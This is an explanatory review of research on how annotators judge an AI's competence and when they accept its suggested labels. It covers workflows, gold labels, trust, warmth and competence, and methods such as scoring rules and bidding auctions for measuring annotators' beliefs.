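# How competent annotators think an AI is, and whether they accept its label suggestions

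## How people label data with AI suggestions

Annotation means assigning a label to a piece of data, such as a category for a photograph, a number for a table in a company report, or a marked span in a sentence. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need labels from the people who do this work, called annotators, to train and test models. An AI now often suggests a label before the annotator has settled on one, and the annotator can accept or reject the suggestion. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied what people do with such suggestions and how much acceptance depends on perceived competence, which is the annotator's belief about how often the AI is right on the task at hand.

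Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired freelancers to identify objects in photographs over fifty rounds, with an AI's suggestions to help them. Each photograph was blurred with visual noise, which made the object hard to make out. The freelancers chose from 16 possible answers: five animals, such as a dog or a bear, five vehicles, such as a truck or a boat, and six everyday objects, such as a clock or a knife.

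The photographs and the AI's labels came from *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), which collected labels from people and from image-recognition networks for 4,800 images. On some images, at least four of five networks named the object correctly while at most one of six people did. On others, all six people were correct and confident, while at most one network was correct. Those networks are old, so their error rates are no guide to current models. But the pattern explains why someone would show workers an AI's suggestions, since a second opinion is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the first.

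### Who annotates, and what the labels are for

In principle anyone can annotate. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) lists researchers, domain experts, company employees, student assistants and crowdworkers. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They are cheap and quick to recruit, and many are experienced. Participants in the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had done a median of 523 earlier tasks on Prolific. Freelancers on a job platform such as Upwork have more to lose from sloppy work, since their ratings and reviews are public. Domain experts, such as doctors who label images of skin cancer, are scarce and expensive, and their grounds for preferring their own answer to an AI's suggestion are very different from a crowdworker's. At Meta, according to *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang,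 Stevens and colleagues, 2024), outside vendors often employ both the annotators and the more experienced auditors who check their work, while Meta's researchers write the guidelines.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much annotation involves AI suggestions, though Almog described the work in late 2025 as "increasingly assisted by AI". Later projects fit that description. The annotation tool *AIANO* (2026) has a built-in large language model (LLM, a system that reads and writes text). LLMs also helped label *SciPaths* (2026), a dataset on how scientific discoveries come about, and the multilingual dataset that Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe in *WhoSaidIt*.

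People still annotate data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) covers 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. Developers use many labels to train models to predict the labels of new items, then score the models on labelled items they held back. Beck points out that if annotators mistake construction vehicles in satellite images for industrial activity, the model learns the same mistake, and the score will not reveal it if the held-back items contain it too. LLMs also depend on human labels after their initial training on bulk text. Annotators write example answers or say which of two outputs they prefer, and developers tune the LLM on the results.

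Social scientists use labels as measurements. Someone who wants to know whether newspapers became more hostile to immigrants over ten years might have annotators rate thousands of articles, then run statistics on the ratings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 computational social science papers relevant to using LLMs as annotators. A large fraction recommended automated labelling without rigorously validating the model, and only four warned that faulty labels could distort the statistical conclusions. Having a person review the AI's labels helps only if that person catches the errors.

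### Suggestion first or answer first

In pre-annotation, the AI's suggestion is already filled in when the annotator first sees the item. For example, a photograph might appear with "bear" ticked, and the annotator looks at the picture and either leaves the tick or moves it. The record then holds only one answer from the annotator, given with the suggestion in view.

Beck and colleagues showed people a table of greenhouse-gas emissions from a company report and a sentence that gave one value "according to the AI", then asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared these suggestions, including the wrong ones, by hand. In the system at Meta, a small language model computed a confidence score for each of eight yes-or-no questions about a social media comment, and the page pre-selected labels that scored 0.5 or more. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared showing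 an LLM's suggestions as plain text, as text with a note that they came from an AI, and as highlighted options in the form.

In the other workflow, the worker labels the photograph before seeing the AI's suggestion. Suppose the worker chooses "dog". If the AI's label is also "dog", there is nothing to decide. If it is "bear", the worker can keep "dog" or change the answer. In Almog's version, the other 14 answers disappear at this point, so a worker who guessed carelessly the first time cannot start again. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also asked people to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice.

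Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call the two workflows concurrent and sequential. They also describe two more, in which advice appears only when the person asks for it or after a delay. One of three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* used a hybrid, in which people saw the advice only after making a first decision, and only if the advice contradicted that decision.

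For a researcher the order matters a great deal, because under pre-annotation nobody can see what the suggestion changed. Suppose a worker's final labels match the AI's on 85 of 100 photographs. Let p be the share of items on which the worker would have chosen the AI's label anyway, and s the share of the remaining items on which the worker gives way to the suggestion. Assuming that nobody abandons an answer because the AI shares it,

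agreement = p + (1 − p) × s

If 85% of annotators' first answers match the AI's suggestions (p = 0.85) and annotators never switch when they disagree (s = 0), final agreement is 85% and the suggestions changed nothing. If 70% match (p = 0.70) and annotators switch in half of the disagreements (s = 0.50), final agreement is also 85%, but the suggestions changed 15 labels in every hundred. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the final agreement rate alone, but the answer-first workflow records the first answers, so they can count the disagreements and the switches.

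Wang and colleagues tested pre-annotation by splitting 46 annotators into two groups, giving only one group suggestions, and comparing their labels on 1,187 pairs of posts and comments. The group with suggestions was about 12% faster, saving roughly three seconds per item. Its accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for the other group, so on average the suggestions made little difference to accuracy, but results for individual labels varied more. Among comments that annotators marked as asking a meaningful question, the share that deserved the mark was 65% without suggestions and 78% with them. For "informative or insightful", the share fell from 63% to 40% with suggestions, though such comments were rare, so chance may account for some of the drop. Comparing groups helps show the overall effect of suggestions, but it cannot show which labels a particular annotator would have chosen alone.

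The answer-first workflow loses much of the time that suggestions could save, because the person does the whole job before seeing the AI's suggestion. It may also change the behaviour under study, since people see the suggestion after working out their own answer rather than together with the item. Steyvers and Kumar report that some studies found better decisions when people answered first, presumably because they reflected more, and that others found no difference.

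Research still relies heavily on having people answer before they see the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, in annotation-like tasks and many others. Twenty had people answer first and four showed the advice straight away (the counts overlap). Twenty recruited novices, and seven simulated the AI. Much of the experimental evidence therefore comes from inexperienced people using a workflow that a busy annotation project has good reason to avoid.

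Some projects deliberately have annotators make their own judgements before they see the AI's. Gao and colleagues at the language-learning company Duolingo had their main annotators judge each sentence before anyone consulted the model's output. They wanted to limit anchoring, in which a value seen first influences a later judgement, whatever the person thinks of its source. In *SciPaths*, experts drafted their own analysis of a scientific paper before turning to an LLM. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed on 69% to 78% of the contributions that a discovery built on, and agreement was similar whether or not they had an LLM's help. This is only mildly reassuring, because the LLM could have changed what annotators agreed on without changing how often they agreed.

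### Gold labels and tasks without a single right answer

To tell whether an annotator was wrong to accept a suggestion, researchers compare it with a gold label, which is the label they treat as correct when they score annotators or models. Gold labels were easy to get for the blurred photographs, because the researchers added the noise to pictures that already had labels. The gold labels for the emissions task came from a two-step process with experts, and Meta's researchers used their auditors' labels. Gold labels can also be wrong. When Meta's researchers rechecked their auditors on a separate task, they estimated the auditors' accuracy at more than 90%.

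Ordinary annotation projects have no gold labels for most of their items, because the purpose of the project is to produce them. Beck observes that a perfect measure of an annotator's quality would make the annotation unnecessary. Project managers instead rely on signs such as speed or agreement with other annotators. Agreement becomes a poor sign under pre-annotation, because two people who accept the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly.

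The photograph and the emissions table are objective tasks, meaning each item has one true label, but that label can still be hard to find. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error in the suggestions they showed participants. Participants caught 82% of the simple slips, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid emissions figure.

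Subjective tasks have several defensible answers, so annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. The Duolingo annotators judged from a single short sentence whether the speaker was, for example, male, adult or vegetarian. A remark about driving suggests an adult in some countries, but in others teenagers drive too. After the team rewrote its guidelines and relabelled a set of sentences, Gao and colleagues compared the new labels with the old ones using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the speaker's gender, kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian and below 0.1 in English and Chinese. These figures probably understate agreement on ordinary sentences, because the team deliberately picked many sentences on which a model and the original annotators disagreed, but the gap between languages is still large.

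Some researchers do without a single gold label for such work. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) studied pre-annotation for FrameNet, a resource that links words to the kinds of situation they evoke. It compared the coverage and diversity of the labels and the time people took, without scoring anyone against one reference answer. In a task like this, it may be unclear what counts as accepting a wrong suggestion. Suggestions can still do harm by leading annotators who would have chosen different reasonable readings to choose the AI's instead.

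### Accepting without knowing who was right

The worker who chose "dog" and then saw the AI suggest "bear" makes a final choice, and the next photograph appears. In most real projects, nobody then tells the worker which answer was correct, because nobody has the gold label. Some projects do give feedback. At Meta, for example, auditors grade annotations, send back those that fall below a threshold, and leave comments that the annotator can read. But such feedback arrives late and covers only the work that auditors have time to check. It also grades the annotator's label, so the annotator can learn only indirectly how often the AI is right.

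Workers must therefore accept suggestions for reasons other than known results. They may be relying on a belief about the AI, which could have come from an accuracy figure in the instructions, a general opinion of AI, or photographs so clear that the AI's mistakes were obvious. Their acceptance may also have little to do with the AI's skill. Leaving a suggested label ticked takes no effort, and anchoring can influence even a worker who thinks poorly of the AI. An explanation has to establish how much of the acceptance depends on believing that the AI is good at the task.

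## What it means to think an AI is competent

Perceived competence is a belief about how well one system does one task. A worker who thinks an AI names blurred objects correctly 85% of the time may not think it could check an emissions table. The worker also needs more than that overall figure to decide between their own answer of "dog" and the AI's suggestion of "bear" for a particular picture. They can hold separate beliefs about how often the AI is right overall, how likely this suggestion is to be right, and whether the AI is better at the task than they are.

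### Overall, on this photograph, and compared with oneself

Imagine that a fifth of the photographs carry so little noise that anyone can name the object, and that the worker has noticed the AI often getting these wrong. The worker might think the AI is right on 45% of the easy photographs and on 95% of the others, which gives

overall accuracy = 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.85

Someone can therefore believe, without contradiction, that the AI is 85% accurate and that its label for a clear picture of a dog is probably wrong. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) complained that researchers had mostly made separate estimates of how hard an item is for people and for an AI, and had rarely compared the two.

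Disagreement also lowers the chance that a suggestion is right, even on a photograph that looks no different from the rest. Suppose a worker expects the AI to be right on 85% of photographs and expects to be right alone on 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 15 labels, they will disagree on about 40.2 of every 100 photographs. The AI will be right on 25.5 of those, the worker on 10.5, and neither on 4.2. A suggestion that contradicts the worker therefore has a 63% chance of being right (25.5 out of 40.2), rather than 85%.

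An annotator can also think an AI is competent without thinking it is better than they are. A dermatologist might think an AI labels 85% of skin images correctly and still expect to do better alone. Conversely, a worker looking at a photograph that is nearly all noise may give the AI only a 40% chance of being right, but its label is still more likely to be correct than a blind guess among 16 answers, which has a chance of about 6%.

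Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built a system for this last case. Earlier designs encouraged people to doubt an AI whenever its confidence was low, even if they were likely to do worse themselves. Participants predicted from job and demographic details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The system inferred each participant's decision rules from a few answers and let the participant correct them. It then estimated the participant's chance of being right, for comparison with the AI's, by checking how well the rules worked on similar cases with known outcomes. In an experiment with 293 people, those given help based on both estimates relied on the AI more appropriately than those who saw only its confidence, especially when it was wrong. People seem to need help with the comparison, perhaps because, as Ma and colleagues note, self-confidence is a poor guide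 to one's real chance of being right.

For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions in January 2023. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. A third of the workers never saw any actual scores. On average, that group expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions per set, and another person to beat them by only 0.8.

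Their estimates of the AI's skill also changed little with how well they thought they had done themselves. As a result, they thought the AI was far better than they were on a set they found hard, but not on an easy set.

The workers who saw real scores expected an AI's ability to vary less across art history, video games, cities and mathematics than another person's. An annotator with that expectation would be inclined to apply the overall 85% to the easy photographs too. But the workers judged sets of 12 questions, so the experiment can't show how people judge a single answer.

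### Trust and attitude to AI

Trust is harder to separate from perceived competence, since in everyday speech "I trust it" often means "I think it's usually right". Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, use a narrower definition from research on organisations. Trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to their actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you. By this definition, trust depends on what is at stake. A doctor who thinks an AI is right about 95% of skin images may still refuse to rely on it because a missed cancer can kill, while a crowdworker with nothing to lose may accept almost every label from an AI that seems mediocre.

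Trust also depends on what people think the other party wants. Samson and Zaleskiewicz gave each of 400 US residents ten tokens and let them send some to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the other player could return any amount. Participants read a short description of that player as a human or an AI agent, with a skill of 1/10 or 10/10, and as either a partner who wanted what was best for the participant or an opponent who wanted what was best for itself. They sent 6.31 tokens on average to the well-meaning players and 4.16 to the selfish ones. Skill mattered much less (5.56 tokens against 4.89). Selfish AI agents got the least, 3.47.

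The experiment shows that people can think a system is highly capable and still not trust it with their money. It does not show that annotators care more about an AI's intentions than about its skill. The other player in this game only decides how much money to give back, and it is unclear what being good at that would mean, whereas in labelling, skill is most of what the annotator wants from the AI.

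Attitude to AI is broader than either, because it is a general liking or wariness that isn't tied to any one system or task. A freelancer may resent AI for taking work away and still concede that this particular system is good at spotting bears. Attitude can affect beliefs about accuracy, but researchers need experiments that measure the two separately to find out how strongly.

### Warmth and competence

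Social psychologists use the word "competence" in a wider sense. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2006), Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that people everywhere judge one another on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth covers perceived intent, including friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, while competence covers perceived ability, including intelligence, skill and creativity. Their theory, the stereotype content model, predicts that people see others as warm when their interests coincide, and as competent when those others have high status.

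*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) applied the model to AI in nine studies with 3,300 people. In one, 154 people rated well-known systems on five-point scales. Game-playing systems averaged 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth. They rated virtual assistants such as Siri about as competent (3.68) but warmer (3.11). Recommender systems, which pick films or videos, scored lower than the assistants on both.

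The researchers then looked for causes. In the last study, 1,040 people played a game with an AI in which each side chose how many of its ten tokens to give away, and each token given was worth five to the receiver. Some of the AI players chose as soon as the round began, while others waited until the participant clicked a button. Participants rated the ones that acted unprompted as more competent (3.68 against 3.36) before seeing what the AI had chosen.

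Whether an AI needs a click has no bearing on how well it plays, so ratings of competence in this sense can change even if people think the AI is right just as often. An AI that fills in labels unasked might seem more competent than an equally accurate one that waits for a request, though McKee and colleagues did not study labelling. They found that people gave more tokens in the first round to AI players that seemed warmer, while perceived competence made no detectable difference. By the second round, both perceived warmth and perceived competence predicted giving.

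### Rating the adviser and rating the advice

People can also think less of an AI without thinking less of what it has produced. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) showed this with texts from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In the first study, 1,003 Americans each read a recommendation on a problem such as fake news or pandemic preparedness. Either a human expert or ChatGPT had written it, and only half of the readers were told which.

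On a seven-point scale, readers who did not know who had written a text rated the AI's competence at 5.35 and the experts' at 5.32. Readers who did know rated the AI at 4.95 and the experts at 5.47. Knowing the author had no meaningful effect on how good people thought the text was or whether they would share it. Two further studies, with 501 and 800 people, used only AI-written advice on personal goals such as saving money. Revealing the author again lowered the AI's rated competence (from 5.67 to 5.24, and from 5.62 to 5.32) but not the rating of the advice. Böhm and colleagues found no significant effect on whether people intended to follow the advice, but could not rule out a small one.

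The competence questions included, for example, whether the author was knowledgeable about the subject. That is closer to a belief about the AI's overall skill than about one suggestion, and the studies suggest that belief in the AI's skill can fall without changing belief in the suggestion. This plausibly happened here because a reader can judge a paragraph about saving money on its merits. The label "bear" contains no argument, so an annotator can only look at the photograph again. If the photograph is too blurred to help, the annotator has little else to go on but an opinion of the AI. The finding therefore probably applies best to items that annotators can check for themselves.

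A fourth study, with 1,004 people, fits this reading. Participants had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice on the problem, and most chose the human expert. Of those who had read earlier texts by human and AI authors, 23% chose the AI if they hadn't learned who wrote which text, and 32% did if they had. Participants may have preferred the human because they thought the AI was less competent, but some may simply have wanted to hear from a person.

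Other studies found the opposite ranking. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated LLMs as more competent than other humans and about equally warm, and the trivia players expected the AI to outscore another person. These results needn't conflict, because Böhm and colleagues compared the AI with an expert on a question of policy, whereas the trivia players compared it with another crowdworker on questions of fact. People tend to judge an AI's competence relative to somebody, so researchers should state who the AI is being compared with.

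### How sure the AI seems

An annotator may also form an impression of how confident the AI is in a label. This impression can differ from the annotator's belief about the AI's accuracy. For example, an AI could seem equally sure of its label for every photograph while the annotator thinks a third of the labels are wrong. Researchers don't always separate the two. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) measured a robot's perceived competence with a standard scale that includes "confident" as one of its six items.

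*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on the connection, designed between late 2022 and 2024. In the first, 113 people watched "another person" and "a robot" decide which of two patches of visual noise hid a faint striped pattern. After each decision, they rated the decider's confidence from 0 to 100. A program generated both sets of decisions from the records of earlier human participants, so the robot and the person were equally fast and accurate. People still rated the robot's confidence higher, at an average of 54 compared with 46 for the person.

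The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures of the robot and spoke of "a computer algorithm" (57 against 48). It was smaller when participants judged which of two countries had more people (63 against 59). In all three experiments, participants also rated the machine as more competent. Across participants, ratings of competence and confidence were only loosely correlated (0.26 to 0.43).

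The last experiment tested whether believing an algorithm is accurate can make it seem more confident. Fifty-seven people first watched two algorithms and learned after each decision whether it was correct. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then secretly set both to 65% accuracy and stopped giving feedback. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident (59 versus 55). Since the two now behaved alike, the difference must have come from what people had learned earlier.

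The effect is small for a 25-point difference in accuracy. It may be an underestimate, because people had seen only 44 decisions by each algorithm and then watched the difference disappear. But it is less than half the gap between the robot and the person, so there may be other causes, such as a general idea that machines don't hesitate.

In an earlier experiment, the fifth in the series, 52 people made their own choice about the striped pattern, which was hard enough that they could expect to be right about two times in three. They then saw advice attributed to either another participant or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The advice disagreed with their choice on 36% of trials, and they switched on 30% of those. The odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice was attributed to the algorithm, although the researchers generated both kinds of advice in the same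 way.

Colombatto and Fleming take this as a sign that attributed confidence affects advice-taking. The experiment can't quite support that, because participants never rated how confident the adviser seemed. They did rate its competence and trustworthiness, and both ratings correlated with advice-taking about equally (0.48 and 0.50). The label "algorithm" evidently affected several beliefs at once, and any of them could have caused the switching. Because participants gave these ratings at the end, they may also have inferred their opinion of the adviser from how often they had followed its advice.

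### Cases that strain the definition

A correct label is easy to define for a photograph of a bear, but much harder to define for the task in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), by Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum. Annotators read social media posts about politicians or social groups and rated how trustworthy, sociable and competent each post made its target seem, from −3 to +3. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 for trust and only 0.30 for competence. The researchers used the average rating as the label.

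If an AI suggested ratings here, "right 85% of the time" could mean that its ratings were close to that average, that they matched the annotator's own reading, or that a reasonable person might give them. An annotator could reasonably hold a different belief about each. The choice of standard matters most when annotators compare the AI with themselves, because an AI can easily be better than an annotator at predicting how most people would read a post, but can hardly be better at knowing how that annotator reads it. Perceived competence still makes sense for subjective work, as long as researchers say which standard they mean.

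People's expectations of AI may also differ on such tasks. When Colombatto and Fleming had 60 people watch others name the emotion on a face, the algorithm's average advantage in attributed confidence and rated competence disappeared. Participants may have thought machines were worse at recognizing emotions, or they may have relied more on what they could see, such as how fast the answer came.

An annotator may also think an AI is skilled but slanted. Suppose an annotator is labelling posts about immigration as hostile or neutral, and suspects that the developer has tuned the AI to overlook hostility. If a post has a correct label, this suspicion is a belief about accuracy, even if the AI has the ability to label the post correctly. The annotator expects the AI to label some hostile posts neutral, but can still think it excellent on everything else. A social psychologist might call such an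 AI competent but cold, but an annotator deciding whether to accept one suggestion should expect it to be wrong more often. If several labels are defensible, the slant may never produce an error, so the worry is about intent and belongs with warmth and trust.

Skill can count against an AI whose aims people dislike. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), people collected coins in a small video game alongside AI players. A player who took a coin of the other player's colour gained one point, and the other player lost two. Among the AI players that did this freely, participants preferred one whose moves the researchers had partly scrambled to one that played well, presumably because the clumsy one did them less damage. *Beyond the Machine* (2026) similarly proposes that people may see a highly autonomous AI as manipulative if it is too capable. This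 is still a hypothesis, but an annotator who suspects an AI of slanting its labels has reason to share the worry, because slanted labels are harder to spot when the system is skilled.

An annotator who thinks AI is wonderful but has never heard of this system will usually still give a number when asked how often it will be right. The trivia players who saw no scores did this, putting the AI's score three questions above their own without any evidence about it. The number is a belief about the system's accuracy, even if it rests only on a general opinion of AI, but the annotator may not have held that belief until the researcher asked. Researchers can check what the number is based on by asking about other tasks. If the annotator gives the same figure for blurred photographs, skin cancer and emissions tables, it mostly reflects an attitude to AI.

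## How to measure what annotators believe about an AI's skill

A project's records show which suggestions an annotator accepted, but not how skilled the annotator thought the AI was. To learn that, researchers have to ask annotators or give them a choice that reveals their belief. Several methods exist, and their results can differ enough to change a study's conclusion.

### Ratings, estimates and questionnaires

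The quickest way to measure this belief is a rating scale. The researcher asks "How competent was the agent?" and offers answers from 1 (not at all) to 5 or 7 (extremely). This works even for tasks with no single right answer, but researchers can't convert the ratings into an error rate. Two annotators who both choose 5 may also be comparing the AI with different people, one with a doctor and the other with a crowdworker.

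Numerical estimates are easier to interpret. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate how often an AI assistant had correctly predicted whether a person was over 21. A researcher can compare this estimate with the AI's stated accuracy (the figure the project gives annotators) and its observed accuracy (how often it was right on the items they worked through). But a single percentage doesn't show whether people think the AI does better on easy photographs than on hard ones, and people may simply repeat a number they saw on the screen. Answers given afterwards also depend on memory. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), which used a scale with the item "What percent of the time was the robot reliable", warns that such answers may miss changes from moment to moment.

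Trust questionnaires are longer and cover more than skill. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used ten items, including "The AI system is competent and effective in fact-checking claims". Others concerned the system's honesty and its developers' intentions, and the last four were about whether the person would depend on its information. Those four can mislead researchers studying acceptance, because they measure people's predictions of the behaviour being studied. If people who say they would use the AI's answers then use them, the researcher has learned little about why. The twelve items in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cover even more, including whether the system is deceptive, whether it "provides security" and whether the person is familiar with it.

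Some questionnaires score different kinds of trust separately. The one used in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) has one score for performance trust (whether the AI is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) and another for moral trust (whether it is truthful or has integrity, for example). The performance score is closer to perceived competence. For projects with little time, *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale. Its scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and they predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The paper also warns that a trust score alone can't establish good judgement. One reason, given by Raees and Papangelis, is that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

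General attitude scales measure what people think of AI as a whole. A typical item is "Using AI increases my productivity". In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate this statement before and after they used an AI tool. Attitude scales are a poor substitute for a question about the specific system, but using both helps a researcher check whether an accuracy estimate reflects more than a liking for AI.

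### Paying for honest estimates

People have little reason to think hard about a question if their answer has no consequences for them. Researchers can offer a bonus for accuracy, but they need a formula that pays the most for an honest answer.

Suppose an annotator reports a probability r that a suggestion is right. The project pays 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if it turns out to be right, and 1 − r² dollars if it turns out to be wrong. If the annotator really believes the probability is p, the payment they should expect on average is

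p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The annotator controls only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. Someone who believes 85% and reports 85% can expect about 87 cents. Reporting 100% or 70% lowers the expected payment to 85 cents.

The method's weakness is that a moderate exaggeration costs an annotator only those two cents. The formula also assumes that people care only about their average payment, but a cautious person may report 50% because it earns 75 cents whether or not the AI is right. The project needs gold labels to calculate the payments, so it can use the method only on photographs that already have them. It should pay at the end, because paying after each photograph would reveal whether the AI had been right.

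The same idea works for a question such as "On what percentage of these photographs was the AI right?" The project pays a fixed sum minus a multiple of the squared error. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, paid students this way for estimates about news articles. Each student earned 2,300 yen minus 0.3 times the squared error, so an error of 10 points cost 30 yen and an error of 50 points cost 750 yen.

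Researchers can also collect paid and unpaid estimates of an AI's accuracy. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify which of three contestants in an old television game show was telling the truth. The researchers then showed them guesses by GPT-4, selected so that 20%, 40% or 60% were right. They asked participants about the AI's accuracy with and without payment, and at different times. They concluded that people who did not know how accurate the AI was relied too much on the poorer sets of guesses because they expected it to do better than it did.

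### Bids and choices

A researcher can also infer belief from how much people will pay to bet on the AI. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) argues for this approach, arguing that rating scales predict behaviour poorly, and describes the usual method, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction. Suppose a worker can buy a ticket that pays 50 cents if the AI labels the next photograph correctly. The worker names the highest price they would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. The worker buys the ticket at the drawn price only if their bid is at least that high.

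The ticket is worth 42.5 cents to a worker who thinks the AI is right 85% of the time. If the worker bids 48 cents, they risk having to pay 45 for it. If they bid 30, they risk missing the chance to buy it for 35. Their best bid is 42.5 cents, and the researcher divides it by 50 to get the worker's estimate of the AI's accuracy.

This works only if the payoff depends on the AI alone. If a worker bids for the AI's help but could earn the same 50 cents by answering without it, the help is worth only the improvement it brings. A worker who expects to be right 70% of the time alone and 85% of the time with the AI's label should bid 7.5 cents, and one who expects to be right 85% of the time either way should bid nothing, although both think equally well of the AI. Anthis and colleagues took bids for an AI that draws diagrams, but participants had to write its instructions, so a low bid could also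 reflect doubts about their own wording.

People also find the auction confusing. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites work on its failure with inexperienced subjects. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people bid for subscriptions to four AI assistants. The researchers explained why honest bids were best, gave examples and then tested people's understanding. Simply asking people for a price is easier but less informative. In the survey for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something for an AI service, but trust did not predict how much they would pay.

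Involving money does not make a measure relevant to what annotators believe about an AI's skill. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) paired questions about trust with a game much like Samson and Zaleskiewicz's, in which the amount people sent depended on how generous they expected the AI to be rather than on its skill at a task.

Letting people choose whether to use an AI, or which one, is simpler. A project could let annotators try two systems and then pick one for the next batch. The choice shows which they prefer but not by how much, and they may pick one because it is faster or because they are curious about a newer system. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which people could consult a lie-detecting algorithm for a small fee or for free. Most declined, while those who used it almost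 always followed it. Participants' beliefs about how well it would do influenced whether they used it. The acceptance rate among those who chose to use it would therefore be a poor guide to the rate among annotators who get suggestions whether they want them or not.

### Testing the instruments against each other

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested whether the instruments agree. In the study, 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each worker made 40 predictions, in two halves of 20. For each one, the worker gave an initial answer, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and then gave a final answer.

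The researchers varied three things about the model. It displayed a confidence score with every prediction, either low (0.5 to 0.8) or high (0.8 to 1). Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Its observed accuracy in the first half was 55% or 95%. Workers learned this figure and their own score at the halfway point. The predictions came from real models of four older types. Within each comparison below, the researchers chose the cases so that every group saw the same predicted answers.

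The researchers used four measures. After each final answer, workers estimated the chance, from 0 to 1, that the model was right (belief). At the end, they rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model in each half (self-reported trust). The researchers also counted how often final answers matched the model's (agreement) and how often workers who had first disagreed with the model changed to its answer (switching).

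Rechkemmer and Yin report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Belief | Agreement | Switching | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence, first half, model 55% right | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
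| High or low confidence, first half, model 95% right | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| High or low confidence, second half | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60%, second half | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55%, second half | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Displayed confidence strongly affected belief but hardly affected behaviour. In the second half, the 95% interval for its effect on switching ran from −0.08 to 0.15, so even the upper end is small. Observed accuracy had its largest effects on switching and self-reported trust. A researcher who had measured only belief would have concluded that displayed confidence mattered more than the model's record, and counting only switches would have hidden the effect of confidence on belief. Stated accuracy affected every measure a little, but in the second half a higher stated accuracy increased switching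 only if the model had also done well in the first half.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that the confidence score may have anchored the belief answers. Workers saw the model's chance of being right as a number between 0 and 1, and soon afterwards had to estimate the same chance on the same scale. Some of the apparent change in belief may just be workers repeating the score they saw.

They also suggest that belief affects behaviour only when it crosses a threshold. In one of the first-half comparisons, high confidence raised belief by 7.2 percentage points on average. With two possible answers, it makes sense to side with the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone whose belief rises from 60% to 67% sides with it either way, so a real change in belief could leave most decisions unchanged.

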